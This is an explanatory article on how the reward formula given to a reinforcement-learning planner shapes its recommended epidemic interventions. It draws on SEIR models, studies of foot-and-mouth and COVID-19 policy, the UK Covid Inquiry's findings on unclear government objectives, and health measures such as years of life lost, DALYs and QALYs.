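# How the choice of objective shapes a reinforcement-learning policy: planning epidemic interventions

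## Reinforcement learning on a simulated epidemic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions, receiving a number after each one, and shifting towards the actions that bring a higher total. It is best known for its uses in games and robotics, but since the COVID-19 pandemic a growing number of researchers have applied it to public health. The program acts as a health authority in a computer simulation of an outbreak and produces a schedule of closures, distancing rules, tests or vaccinations. Someone has to write the formula that scores a schedule, and the program then searches for whatever scores best, without being told which schedules are good. A formula that counts only infections can lead to quite different advice from one that also penalises each week of closed schools, even when the simulated outbreak is the same. How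 far the advice depends on the formula matters in practice to anyone who has to write one or judge a plan produced with one.

### States, actions and rewards

At each step, perhaps a day or a week, the program, called the *agent*, receives a description of the situation, called the *state*. In an epidemic, this might be the number of people at each stage of the disease. The agent picks an *action*, such as closing schools. The simulation then moves forward one step and returns a *reward*, a single number in which harms and expenses count as negative. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. One complete run of the simulated outbreak is an *episode*. Following a policy through an episode produces a sequence of actions, which is the plan an official would read.

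The rewards of an episode add up to the *return*. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long technical overview of the field, defines the agent's task as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. With discounting, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, $T$ the number of steps and $\gamma$ a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything random in the process, since the same policy may meet a mild outbreak in one run and a severe one in the next. $J$ is the objective function, and everything the designer cares about has to reach the learner through it.

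As Murphy explains, the discount factor keeps the sum finite when the process has no end and gives early rewards more weight than late ones. With weekly steps and $\gamma=0.9$, an infection ten weeks away counts for about a third as much as one today ($0.9^{10}\approx0.35$). At $\gamma=0$ the agent maximizes only the current step's reward. If the reward penalizes closures, the agent will then hardly ever close anything, because most of the infections that a closure prevents would have appeared later. When the length of the episode is fixed in advance, the designer can set $\gamma=1$ and count every step equally.

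The state must contain everything about the past that still matters for the future. A simulation can provide all of this information. A real health authority sees positive tests and hospital admissions, which lag behind infections and miss many of them, so some designers show the agent only those signals, or a window of recent history, to make it learn with the same incomplete information.

### The outbreak as a set of equations

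Many of the simulations descend from a model that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927, which sorts a population into compartments and describes the flow between them. The SEIR version has four: susceptible people, who can catch the disease; exposed people, who have caught it but cannot yet pass it on; infectious people; and removed people, who have recovered, died or gone into isolation. Kuniya (2021), in *Structure of epidemic models*, sets out the equations for a closed population of size $N$:

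$$\begin{aligned}
S' &= -\beta SI/N\\
E' &= \beta SI/N-\varepsilon E\\
I' &= \varepsilon E-\rho I\\
R' &= \rho I
\end{aligned}$$

A prime marks the rate of change over time. The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of contacts per day in which an infectious person would pass the disease on. Only a fraction $S/N$ of those contacts fall on someone still susceptible, which gives the term $\beta SI/N$ for new infections. People spend $1/\varepsilon$ days in the exposed compartment on average and $1/\rho$ days in the infectious one. (Most texts write $\gamma$ for the removal rate $\rho$; here $\gamma$ is already the discount factor.)

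The basic reproduction number, $R_0=\beta/\rho$, is the number of people a typical case infects when everyone is susceptible. As susceptible people run out, the reproduction number falls to $R_t=\beta S/(\rho N)$, and the outbreak shrinks once $R_t$ drops below one.

Interventions are usually modeled as a reduction in $\beta$. Masks and physical distancing make each contact less likely to infect, and closures cut the number of contacts; *The Epidemiological and Economic Impact of COVID-19 in Kazakhstan* models its social measures in these two ways. If the measures together remove a fraction $r$ of transmission, $\beta$ becomes $(1-r)\beta$ and the reproduction number becomes $(1-r)R_0$. Kuniya shows that $r$ must exceed $1-1/R_0$ to bring the reproduction number below one. Isolating the sick instead raises the removal rate, and vaccination takes people out of the susceptible compartment.

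*Mitigation Strategies for Pandemic Influenza A* uses the simpler model without an exposed compartment, with an infectious period of 2.6 days, an $R_0$ of 1.8 and a population of 58.1 million. These values imply a $\beta$ of about 0.69 per day, so social distancing would have to remove more than 44% of transmission to make infections decline from the start. One option in the study is a constant reduction in transmission for twelve weeks. If this works well and 95% of the population is still susceptible when it ends, transmission returns to its old rate, $R_t$ is 1.71, and any remaining infection starts to grow again. The value of a closure in week three therefore depends on what the authority does in week fifteen, which is why the choice is treated as a sequential decision problem.

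Among other things, the equations leave out voluntary caution. People cut their contacts when they see many others fall ill, and modellers can represent this by letting the force of infection level off as $I$ rises. Early in the pandemic, Kuniya used a single-peak model to forecast the long-run course of COVID-19, and reports that such models rarely stay close to the data once interventions begin and behaviour changes. A planner trained on a simulation without voluntary caution will probably overestimate how much official restrictions add.

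### How the learner improves

The learner trains by running the simulated outbreak many times, choosing actions more or less arbitrarily at first. Value-based methods estimate, for each state and action, the return that would follow from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After every step, the method moves its estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward received and the estimate for the next state. The policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, in whatever direction raises the average return. The policy is often a neural network that gives a probability to each action. These methods more easily handle actions on a continuous scale, such as a percentage cut in travel. With either approach, the learner has to keep trying actions that look second-best, or it may never find out that they were better.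 Both approaches learn only from the reward, so a harm that carries no penalty and has no effect on later rewards doesn't influence the policy.

Newer planners that use large language models depend just as heavily on a stated objective. In *EpiWorld*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) have a large language model propose interventions, then test the proposals in a simulator trained on past epidemic data and feed lessons from the simulated outcomes back to the language model. On COVID-19 and influenza data, the system reduced cumulative hospitalisation by up to 59% and outperformed reinforcement-learning planners. But its formal problem statement leaves the policy objective open, and someone must specify it before the system can search for a plan. Memon and colleagues suggest several different objectives, including minimising total hospitalisations, lowering the peak load on hospitals, staying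 within a budget, and equity.

### One model, several objectives

A team at IBM Research Africa came close to testing how the choice of objective shapes a policy. *Overcoming Digital Gravity when using AI in Public Health Decisions* (Remy, Walcott-Bryant and colleagues, 2021) describes a decision-support platform that the team built for COVID-19 and also used with malaria models. Most of the paper is about the practical difficulty of moving data, models and software between organisations. On the platform, each epidemic model sits inside an *environment*, a software wrapper that sets the available actions, what the learner observes and how the score is calculated. One model can have several environments, so the same simulated epidemic can be scored in different ways.

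Before any planning, the team used this freedom to fit a model to a country's case data. They wrote an environment in which the actions set the model's parameters and the score was the gap between the model's output and the recorded cases. For planning, they replaced both the actions and the score. In the planning environment, the state is the content of the model's compartments, the action is an integer from 0 to 99 that governs how strict the interventions are, and each step lasts two weeks. The reward is the number of new cases over those two weeks (the cumulative incidence), which the learner tries to keep low. In the convention used above, this is a negative reward. A year has 26 steps, so 100 settings at each step make $10^{52}$ possible sequences, too many to check by hand.

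In the SEIR equations, new infections in a fortnight equal the fall in $S$. Without discounting, the score therefore depends only on the total fall in $S$, which is the number of people infected during the episode. A sharp peak and a long, low plateau score the same if they infect equally many people, so the objective does not reward flattening the curve to spare hospitals, though this may happen as a by-product. The score also does not penalize restrictions. If stricter settings always mean less transmission, no plan can beat holding the strictest setting throughout, since any relaxation can only bring infections forward or add to them.

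The published result fits that reasoning. Remy and colleagues plot infections over time under a very stringent plan, which the algorithm learned, and a lenient one for contrast. Far fewer people catch the disease under the stringent plan, and the peak is lower. The plot is decent evidence that the algorithm optimized for its score, but it doesn't show what the algorithm would have done with a different score.

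The team proposes keeping the same actions and changing only the objective, to see whether another sequence of interventions could have flattened the curve at a lower societal cost. To measure the harm done by the illness, they suggest "Years of effective Life Lost", a measure from health economics that considers how much life a disease takes and not just how many people catch it. They included this measure in some of their environments, along with intervention costs inferred from newspaper sources. But the paper reports no plans trained on societal cost or Years of effective Life Lost, so it does not compare the three objectives. The lenient plan in the plot does not provide that comparison, because the paper does not present it as the best plan under another objective.

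The software builds the newspaper-derived costs into the environment, a detail that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. A user who picks a disease model from the platform's menu is also picking an environment, and so may be choosing an objective, including somebody's estimate of what a lockdown costs, while believing that the choice is about epidemiology.

### What recent studies reward

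Most researchers now write the trade-off into the reward. In the scoping review *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, published in June, Bolshov and Chumachenko (2026) narrowed 512 records to 13 studies in which a deep-learning agent chooses measures such as lockdowns, distancing or school closures. Eleven of the studies balance the severity of the epidemic against social or economic harm, and the other two reward suppression alone.

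Those two studies are less of an exception than they look, because both limited the total amount of intervention. Libin and colleagues had their agent close and reopen schools in a simulated influenza pandemic in Great Britain, with a limit of two, four or six weeks of closure. Samadi and colleagues had theirs weaken the links of an abstract contact network, with a cap on the total reduction in contact. These limits replaced a penalty for intervening. They ruled out always using the strictest setting, so the agent had to learn how to allocate a limited amount of intervention. Libin and colleagues also ran a check that is impractical for most other studies. There are only about six million ways to place six closure weeks in a 43-week season, so for single districts they could search exhaustively for the best plan in a version of the model without randomness. The learned policies came close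 to that plan, so at least on a problem of this size, the agent learned to do nearly as well on its objective as possible.

"Social or economic cost" covers a wide range of formulas. A few studies estimate lost productivity or the burden on health care. More subtract a penalty for the strictness or length of the restrictions, and Bolshov and Chumachenko complain that the economic side is often not based on real economic indicators. Two studies also penalise frequent rule changes.

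Of the studies in the review, one by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to the comparison missing from the IBM paper. It gave the reward economic, health and psychological components and varied the priority of each. When either health or the economy had priority, the agent chose strict lockdowns until infections had fallen to a safe level. When the psychological component had priority, it preferred minimal restrictions, and when all three were balanced evenly, it chose a fairly lenient policy in between. The lockdowns under the economic priority are surprising, and perhaps mean that illness itself was costly to the simulated economy. The simulation had only 500 people on a grid and ran for 50 days with a decision every five days, so the direction of the effect is weak evidence about any real country. But the study does show that changing only the priorities in the reward can change the policy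 that the same learner chooses in the same simulation.

According to the review, learned policies beat rule-based or historical ones in every study. But the studies use different measures of performance, sometimes the reward itself. Shuvo and colleagues, for example, compare algorithms by normalised reward and give no figures for infections or deaths. A high reward is weak evidence that a policy would suit an official who would have defined the reward differently.

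The share of 11 out of 13 is also not reliable for the whole field. Bolshov and Chumachenko required terms from agent-based modelling (simulations that follow individual people) in their search, and acknowledge that they probably missed studies with compartmental models. They also left out work on allocating scarce resources. A second review, *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026), used a different search and drew 19 papers from the medical database PubMed. Weighing "lives and livelihoods" is one of its four main topics, and it tabulates six studies that do this. Five measure health by counting infections, hospital patients or deaths. Only the sixth, by Nguyen and Prokopenko, counts years of healthy life lost, which is similar to what the IBM team proposed in 2021.

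## Stating what the decision-maker wants

A researcher can just choose a reward, but in a real outbreak a minister or health authority has to say what the plan should achieve, and someone then turns that statement into a formula. Officials call many different things objectives, and some of them don't belong in a reward.

### Four kinds of objective

*Decision-making for foot-and-mouth disease control* (Probert, Shea and colleagues, 2016) uses the decision analyst Ralph Keeney's classification of objectives. A *strategic objective*, such as protecting the nation's health, guides everything an organisation does. It can motivate people and help them cooperate, as the goal of eradicating smallpox did, but nobody can use it to decide whether to close schools next week. A *fundamental objective* is what a particular decision is supposed to achieve. To be usable, it must specify a metric, whether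 more or less of it is better, and any deadline, as in "minimise deaths from this epidemic over the next twelve months".

*Means objectives*, such as faster contact tracing, are worth pursuing only because they help achieve a fundamental objective. *Process objectives* concern how people make the decision. During Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, for instance, the authorities met with stakeholders every Friday. Keeping people informed may win their cooperation with a closure, but it doesn't show whether the closure is a good idea.

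The reward should express the fundamental objective, but it is easy to use a means objective by mistake, such as "fewer confirmed cases". Suppose an outbreak infects 10,000 people and testing finds 40% of them, or 4,000 cases. Under a second plan that cuts testing until it finds only 10%, infections could double to 20,000 and the authority would still confirm only 2,000. If the reward counts confirmed cases and testing is one of the available actions, the learner will choose the second plan. Asking why a lower number would be good usually exposes the mistake. Fewer confirmed cases normally mean fewer infections, and therefore less illness and death, which is what the authority cares about. The count is a reasonable substitute only if none of the planner's actions can break that link.

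Probert and colleagues use learning as an example. If an authority treats knowledge about the disease as an end in itself, any action that produces information looks worthwhile, even one that takes staff away from controlling the outbreak. They suggest measuring the value of information in the units of the fundamental objective, for example by asking how many days shorter the outbreak would be if the authority knew the transmission rate.

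The same distinction helps to decide what belongs in the simulation and what belongs in the reward. Some of the planners described earlier have a reward that penalizes frequent rule changes. If stable rules matter only because people follow them more readily, the simulation should represent that as better compliance, and adding a penalty would count the effect twice. The penalty makes sense if people also dislike frequent changes for their own sake.

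### Fifteen objectives for one outbreak

Probert and colleagues then used foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious viral infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, to test how much the fundamental objective changes the recommended action. An outbreak closes export markets, and authorities fight it largely by slaughtering animals. Killing every susceptible animal in a wide area may end the outbreak quickly and help exporters, but ruin the farmers there.

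The simulated outbreak started with ten infected farms among 7,837, in a landscape based on Cumbria in north-west England. Independent teams had developed five models of the disease, labelled A to E in the published results. Each team simulated each of seven actions about 100 times, with livestock movements banned throughout. All seven actions included slaughter on infected farms. The table gives the median cost of each action in model D.

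| Action, in addition to culling infected farms | Median cost, model D (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Vaccinate cattle within 3 km and let them live | 2.96 |
| Vaccinate cattle within 10 km and let them live | 2.97 |
| Nothing further | 4.68 |
| Cull all farms within 3 km | 5.47 |
| Cull farms with dangerous contacts | 6.06 |
| Vaccinate cattle within 3 km, then kill them | 28.85 |
| Vaccinate cattle within 10 km, then kill them | 125.51 |

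The cost in pounds came from a short formula:

$$C = 1000\,N_{\text{cattle}} + 100\,N_{\text{sheep}} + N_{\text{doses}}$$

The first two terms are compensation for culled animals. Each dose of vaccine costs £1, and each animal that the authority vaccinates and later kills costs £1,000. Vaccination within 10 km therefore costs £2.97 million if the authority lets the vaccinated animals live and £125.51 million if it kills them. The epidemic runs the same course in both cases, but the higher figure includes paying for roughly 120,000 extra cattle.

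The study used three metrics: cost, the duration of the outbreak and the number of animals culled. It summarised each metric with five statistics, which were the mean, the median, the variance, the 90th percentile (the value that only one run in ten exceeds) and the probability of passing a threshold, such as £20 million or 50 days. Pairing each metric with each statistic gave fifteen objectives.

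Changing the metric could reverse the ranking of actions. Vaccinating within 10 km and then killing the animals was by far the most expensive action in model D, yet it did well on median duration. Culling every farm within 3 km did very well on median duration in three of the four models that could represent it, but poorly on cost and animals culled. The exception was model D. The modellers attributed the difference to movement restrictions, which the other models tighten around a cull and model D does not.

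Changing only the statistic could have a similar effect. Culling infected farms and doing nothing further ranked well on mean and median cost. On the 90th quantile it ranked badly in every model except A. It is a cheap approach while the outbreak stays small, but in some runs the disease spreads faster than the authority can respond. (Probert and colleagues also say that this action performs consistently poorly across their criteria, which is hard to square with its rank on typical cost.)

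In a made-up example, one plan costs £3 million in 85 runs out of 100 and £25 million in the other 15, while a second costs £8 million every time. The first plan has a lower median cost (£3 million) and mean cost (£6.3 million), but a much higher 90th percentile (£25 million). An ordinary reinforcement learner would choose the first, because it is trained to maximise expected return, which is an average over runs. An official who mainly wants to avoid the £25 million outcome would choose the second, and has to state that preference before training starts. A threshold expresses this preference crudely, because a limit of £20 million makes a run that costs £20.1 million a failure and one that costs £19.9 million a success.

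Vaccinating animals within 10 km and letting them live did well on all three metrics, under every statistic and in every model. In model B, the average outbreak lasted 114 days with vaccination within 10 km and 394 days with culling on infected farms alone. Officials who saw such a result might agree to vaccinate even if they disagreed about the objective.

None of the three metrics includes lost trade, which can make up most of the economic damage in a country that exports livestock. The study measures duration only until the last infected animal is gone. Trade restrictions last longer, and their length depends on whether the authority vaccinated and whether it then killed the vaccinated animals. The fifteen objectives may agree partly because they all leave out trade losses. The cost formula also ignores the extra work of vaccinating a larger area, so the 3 km ring is probably better than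 the 10 km ring in model D, where the two are virtually tied.

A change of objective can also make little practical difference. *Quantifying the Value of Perfect Information in Emergency Vaccination Campaigns* (Bradbury, Probert and colleagues, 2017) compared vaccination rings of 3 to 15 km in simulated UK outbreaks. A 7 km ring minimized cost and the number of animals culled, and a 10 km ring minimized duration. Moving from 7 to 10 km shortened the average outbreak from 247.1 to 242.8 days and raised its expected cost from £891 million to £932 million, small differences that a ranking alone would not show.

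Both studies compare strategies that stay fixed for the whole outbreak. Probert and others trained reinforcement learners on foot-and-mouth disease in 2019.

### Why the objective comes first

*Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* (Shea, Tildesley and colleagues, 2014) describes *adaptive management*, a method for controlling an outbreak while learning about it. The authority first agrees on an objective with stakeholders. It then lists the possible actions, builds several models to cover what it doesn't know, and plans what to monitor. It takes the action with the best expected result, watches what happens, adjusts its confidence in each model and chooses again. This produces a policy, as in reinforcement learning, with the objective expressed as a reward or a cost.

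Without an objective, nobody can say what a piece of information is worth. Shea and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated foot-and-mouth outbreak across 188,496 British farms, where the authority doesn't know how far the virus travels between farms. They ran three versions of the model with different patterns of spread, aiming to minimise the cost of lost livestock. In the version based on the 2001 epidemic, the cheapest strategy included culling the farms next to an infected one. In the other two versions, not culling those farms cost no more, and in one of them it was clearly cheaper.

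With a weight of one half on the 2001 version and one quarter on each of the others, the best single strategy had an expected cost of £696.0 million. If the authority could find out which version was right before acting, it would choose the cheapest strategy for that version, and the expected cost would be

$$0.25\times55.1+0.5\times1162.2+0.25\times221.1\approx650.1$$

in millions of pounds. The knowledge is therefore worth at most £45.9 million. With duration as the objective, the answer would come out in days, and a different unknown might turn out to be the most important one to resolve.

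Some information is useful whatever the objective. Bradbury and colleagues calculated the gain from resolving uncertainties when the objective was cost, animals culled or duration. For each objective, knowing how many animals vets could vaccinate per day would bring more than 85% of the gain from resolving all the uncertainties they studied. An authority could find out this daily capacity before anyone has settled on an objective.

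Shea and colleagues also allow the authority to revise the objective during an outbreak, for instance when new stakeholders join. This is sensible, but an authority that changes its objective after seeing the results can make almost any plan look like a success. It should therefore record the objective it had when it chose the plan.

### When stakeholders want different things

Consulting stakeholders may produce conflicting objectives. Marsot, Rautureau and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Stakeholders Influence, Geographic Level and Risk Perception on Strategic Decisions*, simulated foot-and-mouth outbreaks in France and gave each of three stakeholders its own measure of loss: public spending for the government, the number of slaughtered herds for public opinion, and lost exports for the food industry. The study compared seven strategies that combined slaughter and vaccination in different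 ways.

If one strategy had to be used nationwide, the best choice for both the government and public opinion was to vaccinate within 10 km and let the animals live. The food industry's average losses were lowest when animals within 1 km were vaccinated and then slaughtered. The Cumbrian study left out lost exports, and in this French model they are enough that the objectives no longer all favour letting vaccinated animals live.

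The industry's choice also depended on its attitude to risk. Marsot and colleagues assumed that a risk-averse decision-maker picks the strategy with the smallest standard deviation. For exports, that strategy was to vaccinate only cattle and breeding pigs and let them live. It raised average losses from €276 million to €308 million but cut the standard deviation from €503 million to €456 million. The standard deviation is a questionable measure of caution, because an unexpectedly mild outbreak raises it just as much as an unexpectedly severe one.

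Disagreement was greater when each region chose its own strategy. Pre-emptive slaughter was the best choice for limiting lost exports in 16 of 21 regions, but vaccination was the best for limiting the number of slaughtered herds in 18. In Champagne-Ardenne, five of the seven strategies could come out best, depending on how much weight each stakeholder received. In Franche-Comté, the basic strategy of slaughtering only infected herds was best under every weighting. Some strategies may have come out best in a region by chance, since the study simulated only 50 outbreaks per region for each strategy and the outcomes varied enormously.

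Marsot and colleagues did not ask the French public or the food industry what they wanted. The number of slaughtered herds is the researchers' guess at what the public cares about. Asking them might have revealed other concerns, such as the treatment of the animals or the survival of small farms.

### What governments said they wanted from COVID-19 policy

The UK's public inquiry into the pandemic has examined how clearly the country's four governments stated their aims. The UK government initially tried to slow the spread of the virus, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, but by 13 March 2020 it was clear that this risked overwhelming the health service. The official slogan that spring was "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives", and by July it was "Stay Alert, Control the Virus, Save Lives". In Keeney's terms, each slogan combines an instruction,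 a means objective and something close to a fundamental objective. "Save lives" has no metric or deadline, and it leaves unclear whether a death from postponed cancer treatment counts.

A government could have a more exact objective behind its public slogans, but the inquiry's chair, Hallett (2025), found in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that scientific advisers often had no clearly stated policy objectives and did not know which measures ministers had ruled out. John Edmunds, one of the government's modellers, told the inquiry that his group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he was unsure that such radical measures were politically acceptable. In Wales, the scientific adviser Robert Hoyle asked at his first meeting what the strategy was. He was told, essentially, "to reduce harm or harms", and was never convinced that the strategy became any clearer.

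The governments also argued over whether their stated objective should be to suppress the virus or eliminate it. In July 2020 ministers from all four agreed to draft a statement with the joint objective of suppressing the virus, but it did not appear until 25 September. Hallett reports that the UK government blamed the delay on Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's First Minister, who wanted a commitment to eliminate the virus. Sturgeon eventually conceded that the UK government "simply won't use the word". Officials had advised the UK minister Michael Gove to keep the statement to high-level shared objectives, to avoid drawing attention to differences between the nations.

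A planner would pursue suppression and elimination very differently. If the objective is suppression, cutting infections further brings little benefit once they are low, and a reward that also penalises restrictions will favour easing the restrictions. If the objective is elimination, the last few infections matter most, because even a fall from a thousand cases to ten does not achieve it.

It is hard to tell how much such differences shaped what the governments did. Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, said that Scotland and Wales were more cautious about leaving lockdown. The First Ministers of the devolved nations said that the virus was spreading differently in each place. Either could explain different rules. Two governments with the same objective, and even the same policy in the reinforcement-learning sense, will act differently if one has more infections than the other. An outsider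 therefore can't reliably infer a government's objective from its decisions alone.

None of the four governments had a strategy for leaving the first lockdown when they entered it. They also failed to examine the wider effects of lockdown seriously enough, including the effects of school closures on children's education and health, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*. *Children in the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, a briefing by the children's rights group CRAE, quotes Gove's admission that the government "did not pay enough attention to the impact particularly on children". A reward function with no term for schooling would also leave out the effects of closing schools.

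Hallett concludes that future governments should agree and announce their objectives as soon as possible after an emergency begins, and keep them under review. She suggests some guiding principles: minimising different types of harm, fairness, protecting the most vulnerable, and weighing risks against benefits. She accepts that these will conflict but doesn't rank them. The principles are mostly strategic objectives, and a programmer would still need to know how much of one harm the government would accept to avoid another. The Institute for Government, a think tank, said that the need for clear objectives was already known, and that it is less clear how future governments should manage their decision-making.

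### Who is entitled to set the objective

Hallett gives governments the job of choosing the guiding principles, with expert advice. Scientists can present options and their probable effects, but decision-makers set the policy. There is a strong case for this division, because epidemiologists can estimate how many infections a school closure prevents, but their training doesn't equip them to judge how many weeks of schooling are worth losing to prevent those infections, and voters can't remove them if they get it wrong. Advisory groups may also have too narrow a membership to make this judgment. Scotland's COVID-19 advisory group had no direct expertise in ethics or health economics, and no direct representation of the people most at risk.

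"The government" can still mean very few people. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that UK decision-making often sidelined the Cabinet and that a small group of ministers held authority in Scotland, while the Welsh Cabinet took part fully and decided mostly by consensus. The inquiry recommends that the UK government have a strategy group to set the overall approach at each stage of a long pandemic and decide on major interventions such as lockdowns. Modellers would then at least know whom to ask, but this would not ensure that the group considers people who are not represented in its discussions, as children were not in 2020.

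Political choices can also look irrational to an analyst who has a different objective. Marsot and colleagues describe how the French government in 2007 concentrated vaccination against bluetongue, another livestock disease, in the areas that had suffered most the year before. They say this was clearly not optimal in epidemiological or economic terms, but that it satisfied the farmers who had lost most. If the government also wanted to help those farmers, the choice may have been reasonable. An analyst who left that aim out of the objective would be overruling the government without saying so.

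Probert and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect ministers to supply a metric and a statistic, but believe modellers can find out whether a policy-maker cares more about the average outcome or about avoiding a disaster. They also suggest first calculating the results under many candidate objectives, then asking officials to decide only where the recommended actions differ. If officials still give no answer, modellers have to guess, as Edmunds did about lockdown in early March 2020.

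## Choosing the health measure: cases, deaths or years of life lost

An authority trying to reduce the harm from a disease must choose how to measure that harm, usually as infections, deaths or years of life lost. The choice matters most when one plan protects the people who spread the disease and another protects the people most likely to die of it. Researchers have studied this conflict most closely for vaccines, because early doses are scarce.

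### The measures and their formulas

Suppose a simulation divides the population into age groups. For group $a$, let $I_a$ be the number of infections during the episode, $f_a$ the infection fatality rate (the share of infected people who die) and $L_a$ the remaining life expectancy in years.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | $\sum_a I_a$ | How ill people become |
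| Confirmed cases | $\sum_a c_a I_a$ | Infections that testing misses |
| Deaths | $\sum_a f_a I_a$ | Illness in survivors, and the age of the dead |
| Years of life lost (YLL) | $\sum_a f_a I_a L_a$ | Illness in survivors |
| Years lived with disability (YLD) | $\sum_a I_a w_a t_a$ | Deaths |
| Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) | YLL + YLD | Usually, the health people had before infection |
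| Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) lost | $\sum_a I_a (f_a Q_a + q_a)$ | Harm other than to health, such as lost schooling |

*Deriving effective vaccine allocation strategies for pandemic influenza* uses the sums for infections, deaths and YLL as alternative objectives for allocating a fixed supply of vaccine. In the row for confirmed cases, $c_a$ is the share of infections that testing finds.

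For YLD, $w_a$ is a *disability weight* between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), and $t_a$ is how long the illness lasts, in years. If 1,000 people are ill for two weeks with a weight of 0.1, together they lose about 3.8 years of healthy life. A DALY is one year of healthy life lost through either illness or early death.

QALYs measure health, counting a year in perfect health as 1 and being dead as 0, with poorer states of health in between. In the formula, $Q_a$ is the quality-weighted life that a person loses by dying and $q_a$ is the average loss from the illness itself. Liu, Sandmann and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising health and economic impacts of COVID-19 vaccine prioritisation strategies*, put the loss from illness at 0.0307 QALYs for each symptomatic case of COVID-19, including hospital treatment and long COVID. This equals about eleven days in perfect health, but 10,000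 such cases add up to 307 QALYs, about as much as six people lose by dying with 50 healthy years ahead of them. Because YLL counts only years lost to death, it can miss most of the damage from a disease that rarely kills.

DALYs can also be part of the reward. In *A general framework for optimising cost-effectiveness of pandemic response* (Nguyen and Prokopenko, 2022), a planner chooses a level of social distancing each week for a simulated Australian town, and its reward combines the DALYs averted with the cost of the distancing.

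The basic SEIR model has no age groups, so every infection carries the same risk of death and every death accounts for the same number of years of life lost. Unless crowded hospitals raise the fatality rate, deaths and years of life lost are therefore fixed multiples of infections, and a learner rewarded only for health will choose the same plan whichever of the three measures the reward uses.

### An example with two age groups

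Suppose an authority can afford only one of two options. Option A averts 10,000 infections among young people, who would each lose 50 years of life if they died. Option B averts 4,000 infections among old people, who would each lose 10 years. The table shows the results for two diseases with different fatality rates.

| Disease and option | Infections averted | Fatality rate | Deaths averted | YLL averted |
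|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disease, A | 10,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 1,500 |
| First disease, B | 4,000 | 2% | 80 | 800 |
| Second disease, A | 10,000 | 0.02% | 2 | 100 |
| Second disease, B | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | 2,000 |

For both diseases, A is better on infections and B is better on deaths. A is also better on years of life lost for the first disease, but B is better on that measure for the second.

If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the deaths averted, B saves more lives but fewer years exactly when

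$$1<\frac{D_B}{D_A}<\frac{L_A}{L_B}$$

A death among the young loses five times as many years of life as a death among the old, so B has to avert more than five times as many deaths as A to be better on YLL. It averts 2.7 times as many for the first disease and 100 times as many for the second. Because A averts 2.5 times as many infections as B, B is better on deaths but worse on YLL when the old are between 2.5 and 12.5 times as likely as the young to die once infected. Below that range A is better on every measure, and above it B is better on both deaths and YLL.

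Diseases differ greatly in the ages at which they kill. The average age of those who died was 27 in the 1918 influenza pandemic and 65 in the 1957 pandemic, according to *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions*. For COVID-19, the fatality rates that Liu and colleagues used rise from 6.7 deaths per million infections in the youngest group to 81,000 per million in the oldest. That is a ratio of about 12,000, far larger than the ratio between the groups' remaining life expectancies.

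Simulated results in *Risk factor targeting for vaccine prioritization during the COVID-19 pandemic* show the pattern across a whole adult population, excluding residents of long-term care facilities. The study estimated what vaccinating each age group would avert over six months. This report divides the study's totals by the number of people vaccinated.

| Age | Cases averted per 100,000 vaccinated | Deaths averted per 100,000 vaccinated | DALYs averted per 100,000 vaccinated |
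|---|---|---|---|
| 80+ | 640 | 240 | 1,550 |
| 70–79 | 860 | 95 | 1,320 |
| 60–69 | 1,330 | 52 | 1,060 |
| 50–59 | 1,410 | 24 | 690 |
| 40–49 | 1,280 | 10 | 370 |
| 30–39 | 1,320 | 4 | 200 |
| 20–29 | 1,190 | 1 | 80 |

A dose averts the most deaths and the most DALYs in people over 80, and the most cases in people in their fifties. In total, people in their sixties account for the most DALYs averted (39,000, against 20,000 for the over-80s), but only because there are nearly three times as many of them to vaccinate. When doses are scarce, the authority needs the figure per dose rather than the total.

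### Choices inside a year of life lost

YLL depends on the analyst's choices as well as on data, because $L_a$ involves several decisions. The first is which life table, or set of remaining life expectancies by age, to use. Liu and colleagues used each country's own. This is natural for a national plan, but in an international comparison it makes a death count for less in a country where people die younger. A single standard table avoids this problem, but it credits some people with years they would probably not have had.

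A cruder method can understate the years of life lost by the oldest people. *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling* subtracts the average age at death from British life expectancy at birth, 81.5 years. Applied to individuals, this method would count only 1.5 years lost when an 80-year-old dies, although people who reach 80 typically live several years more.

The second decision is whether to discount future years, as health economists commonly do. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends 3.5% a year. At a yearly rate $d$, losing $L$ years counts as

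$$\frac{1-(1+d)^{-L}}{\ln(1+d)}$$

years. At 3.5%, 50 years shrink to 23.9 and 10 years to 8.5, so a young death counts for 2.8 old ones instead of five. For the first disease in the example, A's lead on YLL narrows from 1,500 against 800 to about 716 against 677. At 5% the order reverses, with 561 for A and 633 for B. The switch comes at just under 4%, and both rates are in ordinary use. *Estimation of the Health Impact and Cost-Effectiveness of Influenza Vaccination*, a Canadian analysis, discounts at 5% and counts 18.5 QALYs for the death of a child under six and 2.4 for the death of someone over 65.

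The discount rate in YLL applies to the years the person would otherwise have lived. It is separate from the learner's discount factor $\gamma$, which weights a death by when it occurs in the episode. A designer who sets $\gamma=1$ to treat every week equally may still be using a YLL figure that someone else discounted.

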